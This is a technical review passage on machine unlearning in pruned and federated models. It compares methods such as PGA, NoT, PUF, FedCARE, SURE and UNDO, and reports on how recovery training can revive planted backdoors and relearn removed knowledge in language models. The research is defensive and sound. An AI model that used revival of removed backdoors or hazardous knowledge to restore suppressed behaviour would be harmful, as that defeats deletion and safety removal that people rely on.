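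The table covers ten clients, one of which leaves. Each gap is the difference, in percentage points, between a model's accuracy on that client's data and the retrained model's. The first three rows use a ResNet-18, and the last uses MiT-B0, a transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

| Dataset and clients' data | Gap before unlearning | PGA | NoT | PUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, IID | 21.8 | 14.8 after 12.1 rounds | 12.6 after 6.5 rounds | 4.9 after 4.1 rounds |
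| CIFAR-100, non-IID | 29.4 | 4.3 after 7.0 rounds | 9.9 after 12.8 rounds | 2.4 after 7.3 rounds |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 7.5 | 3.2 after 11.5 rounds | 3.1 after 16.9 rounds | 2.0 after 10.4 rounds |
| CIFAR-100, non-IID, MiT-B0 | 26.5 | 4.4 after 6.9 rounds | 10.1 after 15.5 rounds | 2.5 after 13.8 rounds |

Retraining took about 200 rounds for the ResNet-18 and 50 for the transformer. PUF left the smallest gap in every row, and Mora and colleagues report that a larger η narrows it further but makes recovery longer. With IID data, NoT left more than half of the original gap.

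The number of recovery rounds is a weak measure of forgetting. In every setting, the original model already had higher test accuracy than the retrained one, so a model can meet the stopping rule while retaining the departing client's influence. Unlike continued training and NoT, PUF needs that client to cooperate for a round, so it cannot be used when the client is an attacker.

### When continued training may be enough

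Continued training is a reasonable first attempt when the unwanted behaviour conflicts with the retained data, or when only a small part of the training supported it. It removed the face-recognition backdoor and, in Wei and colleagues' test, the backdoor from a single attacker among ten clients. It is less safe against larger groups of attackers, since part of the backdoor survived ten rounds of continued training in FedUP's ablation. It may also be enough when the goal is to keep a model up to date and nobody has asked for deletion, because it reduces accuracy only slightly.

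To check a deletion request, a server can compare the model's accuracy on the forget data with its accuracy on similar data it has never seen. If accuracy is clearly higher on the forget data, continued training has not removed that data's influence, as in Jia and colleagues' test on random CIFAR-10 images. Equal accuracy doesn't show that the influence is gone, because an average can hide a few memorised examples.

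Skewed client data speeds up forgetting, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose clients with equal amounts of data have trained a model until their gradients g_i sum to zero. When client u leaves, the remaining gradients sum to −g_u. Training moves the weights against this sum, so along +g_u, which raises the departing client's loss. The first step of continued training is therefore the same as gradient ascent on the data to be forgotten.

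The strength of that push depends on how much the clients' best weights differ. If the best weight is 1 for one client's data and 3 for another's, the shared model settles on 2. When the second client leaves, training moves the weight to 1, as retraining would. With IID data, the best weights are nearly the same, so g_u is close to zero and the model keeps details memorised from the departing client. The same happens with skewed data if the model is large enough to fit every client exactly.

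Wei and colleagues' results follow this pattern. Continued training left a 22-point gap from the retrained model with similar data and a 15-point gap with strongly skewed data. In Mora and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests, NoT closed 42% of the gap with IID data and 66% with non-IID data, but this is weaker evidence because the non-IID runs also trained for twice as many rounds. Even the 15-point gap is too large for continued training to count as deletion.

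## Whether recovery training restores what was meant to be removed

Recovery training lowers the loss on whatever data it uses, so it can restore a deliberately pruned ability. Some of what returns is harmless because the retained data alone would teach it, as the overlapping example in the previous section showed. Recovery undoes the removal when it brings back more than the retained data alone would teach.

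### Relearning a pruned concept

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tried to prune the concept of place names from three small language models that label the names in a text. They ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to location names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the models. As a control, they pruned random neurons from one model. The table shows F1 scores for all types of name, not only locations.

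| Model and pruned neurons | Original | Pruned | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, location neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, location neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT regained 98% of its lost score in two epochs. The concept also moved earlier in the network. Before pruning, layer 6, the last layer, had the largest share (22%) of the neurons most responsive to location names. After retraining, it had 9%, and layer 4 had the most, at 20%. Neurons that already had a related role seemed to take over most readily, although Lo and colleagues caution that the link is uncertain. One neuron that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" also responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian" after retraining.

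However, the retraining data was the same dataset as before, and it contained the concept, with 7,140 labelled location names making up about 30% of all its names. The experiment therefore shows that a damaged model quickly relearns a concept when retrained on it, which is a weaker result than relearning the concept from data without it. The pruning also wasn't specific to locations. DistilBERT's F1 score fell by about 95% on locations and 96% overall, and random pruning did more damage to DistilGPT2 than targeted pruning.

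### A backdoor revived by clean data

Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *FedCARE*, using recovery data that did not contain what they had removed. One of ten clients planted a backdoor in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They removed that client's influence by gradient ascent on its data, with a correction to protect the other clients' knowledge. The remaining clients then trained the model on their own clean images.

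The backdoor worked 45.77% of the time after ordinary federated recovery, but never after a restricted form of recovery, described below. Both runs used the same unlearning step, so the difference came from the recovery. Ordinary recovery restored the backdoor, probably because gradient ascent leaves the model close to the original, which had a low loss on the retained data. Moving back towards the original weights may be the quickest way to lower that loss again, but it also brings back the backdoor.

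With FedUP, the backdoor success rate stayed at 2% to 4% after pruning and recovery, so recovery training doesn't always restore a backdoor. But the two studies used different attacks, numbers of attackers and recovery lengths, so they don't show that backdoors are less likely to return after pruning than after gradient ascent. Results for NoT also differed between studies. It removed the backdoor in Romandini and colleagues' tests, but in the other study the backdoor still worked 38.64% of the time.

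### Benign relearning

Training a language model on harmless text can also restore content it had unlearned, an effect called benign relearning. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied this effect with a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They trained a 7-billion-weight Llama-2 model on the whole set, then made it unlearn ten of the authors. The test was whether the model could still give those authors' full names when asked. They then trained the unlearned model on one of two harmless sets of questions.

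| Further training | Similarity to the forgotten questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other questions about the forgotten authors | 0.23 | No names returned |
| Questions asking for other authors' names | 0.45 | Names returned after a few updates |

The results are for a model after 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent. The similarity of two texts is 1 − d/n, where d is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other and n is the number of characters in the longer text. For example, "born in Rome" and "born in Nice" differ by three edits out of 12 characters, so their similarity is 0.75.

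The first set contained the forgotten names, in questions such as where a particular author was born, but training on it did not restore them. Yoon and colleagues conclude that shared sentence structure matters more than shared subject matter. The forgotten answers all repeat a phrase like "the full name of the author is", followed by a name. Unlearning raised the loss on the repeated phrase much more than on the names. Training on other authors' names then restored the phrase, and the forgotten names returned too.

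The second set came from the retained data, and ordinary recovery training would use the same kind of examples. Leaving out the forget data therefore does not prevent relearning.

Sentence structure doesn't fully explain relearning, though. An earlier benchmark study had attributed relearning to subject matter, but it gave larger training sets more updates. When Yoon and colleagues used the same number of updates for each set and recorded the best score at any point, most of the differences disappeared. In one test, meaningless placeholder text revived answers about Harry Potter roughly as well as descriptions of Harry Potter did. They point out that both texts scored about 0.18 to 0.19 for similarity to the forgotten questions. Such low scores hardly suggest shared structure, so the unlearning may have been shallow enough for almost any training to disturb it.

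Their remedy is to rephrase the forgotten questions in many ways before unlearning. This lowered the similarity between the second set and the forgotten questions from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of unlearning, no names returned. Forgetting also took fewer steps, which did less damage to the rest of the model, and the average score on retained authors was 0.31 instead of 0.16. None of these experiments involved pruning, but a pruned model recovers by the same kind of training.

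### What a mask can keep

When someone prunes a network for size and later receives a deletion request, the mask may depend on the deleted data. Recovery with a fixed mask leaves that influence in place, however much the surviving weights change. A mask that removes 60% of the weights can carry up to 0.97 bits per weight, or about 1.3 megabytes for a network with 11 million weights. Gadhikar and Burkholz's experiments suggest that some of this information is useful, since a mask and the signs of its weights were enough to match learning-rate rewinding on CIFAR.

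Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning*, argue that deleting training data should also cover its influence on the pruning mask. They pruned 60% of a ResNet-18's weights, then deleted 5% of the training data and repeated the training and pruning. Only about 58% of the pruned positions were the same in the two masks. They take this as evidence that the deleted data had shaped the first mask.

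The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because two random masks that each remove 60% of the weights would share about 60% of their pruned positions. The comparison also lacks a control with two masks from training runs that use the same data but different random seeds. Without one, ordinary variation between training runs could explain the whole difference.

Their remedy, called un-pruning, updates the mask along with the weights:

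1. Give the pruned weights new nonzero values, either random or from the start of the original training.
2. Apply an existing unlearning method to the full network.
3. Return a set share of the pruned weights to the mask, choosing the largest, and set the others back to zero.
4. Repeat these steps several times, then remove the smallest weights until the network is as sparse as before.

For example, a network with 60% of its weights pruned could regain 5% of its total weights in each of four rounds. It would then be 40% pruned, and the last step would prune it back to 60%.

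Xiao and colleagues combined this procedure with six unlearning methods. At 60% sparsity, it took between 48 and 1,778 seconds, compared with 12,217 for retraining and pruning again. They report that it brought the mask closer to the one from retraining. But for five of the six methods, the divergence between the two networks' surviving weights barely changed, from 19.68 before un-pruning to between 19.32 and 19.68 afterwards. The Fisher method reduced it further, to 16.85.

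They also tried to reconstruct training images from the networks. The reconstructions were less accurate after un-pruning, which suggests that the network held less information about the images. However, un-pruning changes the weights as well as the mask, so this test doesn't show how much the mask had revealed.

### Recovery that damps or blocks the return

Recovery can also limit changes to the weights most closely tied to the forget data. Chen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Split Federated Unlearning*, did this for a form of federated learning in which clients run the first layers of a model and a server runs the rest. Their method, SURE, gives every weight two importance scores between 0 and 1, F for the forget data and R for the retained data. Both scores are based on the squared slope of the loss times the squared weight. The method first shrinks or reverses weights with a high F in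 one layer. During recovery, it then adjusts every slope:

adjusted slope = (1 + 0.25R)(1 − 0.75F) × slope

A weight with F = 0.8 and R = 0.1 moves at 41% of its normal speed, while one with F = 0.1 and R = 0.8 moves at 111%. Even a weight with F = 1 keeps at least a quarter of that speed, so it can still move back towards its old value.

*FedCARE* blocks the return more firmly. The clients freeze the layers that extract features from the images and train only the final classifier. The server then removes any part of their combined update that points back towards the original classifier:

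safe update = Δ − max(0, Δ · v) v

Here Δ is the combined update and v is a unit vector pointing from the unlearned classifier's weights to the original ones. Both restrictions were necessary to remove the backdoor completely. With only the frozen layers, the backdoor still worked 20.71% of the time, and with only the server's filter it worked about 30% or 37% of the time (the paper gives both figures). The full method had a test accuracy of 79.42%, close to the retrained model's 80.01%.

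The overlapping linear example shows a drawback of both approaches. The original weights are (2, 3). Pruning sets w₂ to zero, and recovery then trains on the retained input (0.8, 0.6) until the model's output for that input is correct again.

| Procedure | Final weights | Forgotten answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recovery | (3.44, 1.08) | 1.08 |
| Recovery with w₂'s slope cut to a quarter | (3.97, 0.37) | 0.37 |
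| Recovery with *FedCARE*'s filter | (4.25, 0) | 0 |
| Retraining from zero | (2.72, 2.04) | 2.04 |

Damping and filtering keep the forgotten answer low, but here the retained data supports an answer of 2.04, so these restrictions move the model further from the retrained one. They make more sense for removing a backdoor, which should not return, than for removing a departing client's data when it resembles the other clients'.

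Chen and colleagues tested damping after removing one client from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on the removed client's data. The retrained models in the first two rows also updated only the part shown.

| Part of the model updated | Retrained | Ordinary recovery | Damped recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients' part | 68.14% | 66.25% | 67.83% |
| Server's part | 65.37% | 71.03% | 67.43% |
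| Both | 64.13% | 66.85% | 65.34% |

Damped recovery came closer to retraining in every row, but this is only weak evidence in its favour. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the standard deviations for the two kinds of recovery ranged from 1.8 to 4.9 points. The study also didn't test whether the removed data's influence returned with further training.

### Distilling into a damaged copy

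Restricting recovery updates does little about knowledge that remains in the weights but no longer affects the outputs. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that much of this knowledge can remain. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster.

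A student trained in the same way to match the English-only model, but starting from random weights, relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The inherited weights therefore still contained knowledge of Korean that was no longer visible in the outputs.

Their method, UNDO, uses this finding in three steps:

1. Suppress the unwanted ability with an existing unlearning method.
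2. Make a copy of the suppressed model and damage all its weights.
3. Train the copy to match the suppressed model's outputs until it regains at least 95% of that model's performance on the wanted tasks, or until it has used all the available data once.

The damaged weights are

(1 − α)w + αβN

where w is the suppressed model's weight, N is random noise, β sets the amount of noise and α sets the overall damage. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with α and β both at 1 the copy starts from random weights. The method resembles pruning followed by distillation, except that the damage affects every weight and the teacher is the unlearned model. Using the original model as the teacher, as is usual after pruning for size, could bring the unwanted ability back.

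More damage slowed relearning, but recovery then took more computation. An α of 0.2 helped noticeably on the language task, while removing multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract required at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained without the unwanted data, and used 60% to 80% of the computation.

That saving is small compared with those in the federated pruning studies. But those studies did not measure relearning speed, so their faster recovery may have kept more of what the models were supposed to forget.

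UNDO also worked less well on a larger model. With Gemma-2-2B and a test of hazardous knowledge, it slowed relearning but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off between the two. Lee and colleagues think they distilled the model too briefly, on an amount of text equal to 0.015% of its original training data. The suppressed model must also suppress the knowledge thoroughly, since a student can learn whatever its outputs still reveal.

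### Checks for a recovered model

A recovered model needs several checks besides its accuracy on the forget data:

- Measure the forgotten content throughout recovery and report the highest value. Yoon and colleagues found that it can return and fade again, so a single measurement at the end may miss it.
- Compare how quickly the recovered model and a model that never saw the forget data learn it. Lee and colleagues repeated this comparison with several learning rates and used the fastest relearning. If the recovered model learns faster, some of the old knowledge probably remains.
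- Train the recovered model further on retained data that has the same form as the forget data, since this is what revived the authors' names.
- Test the internal features with a linear probe, and compare the result with a retrained model's.
- If the mask is older than the deletion request, compare it with masks made from the retained data. Include several masks made from the same data to show how much they normally vary.
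- Treat membership inference as supporting evidence only. Xiao and colleagues could move some of its scores anywhere between 0 and 1 by slightly changing the balance of training and test examples.

Several of these checks require retraining a model, which unlearning is meant to avoid. A server could run them on a trial deletion before relying on a method, then use the checks that don't require retraining for each real request.
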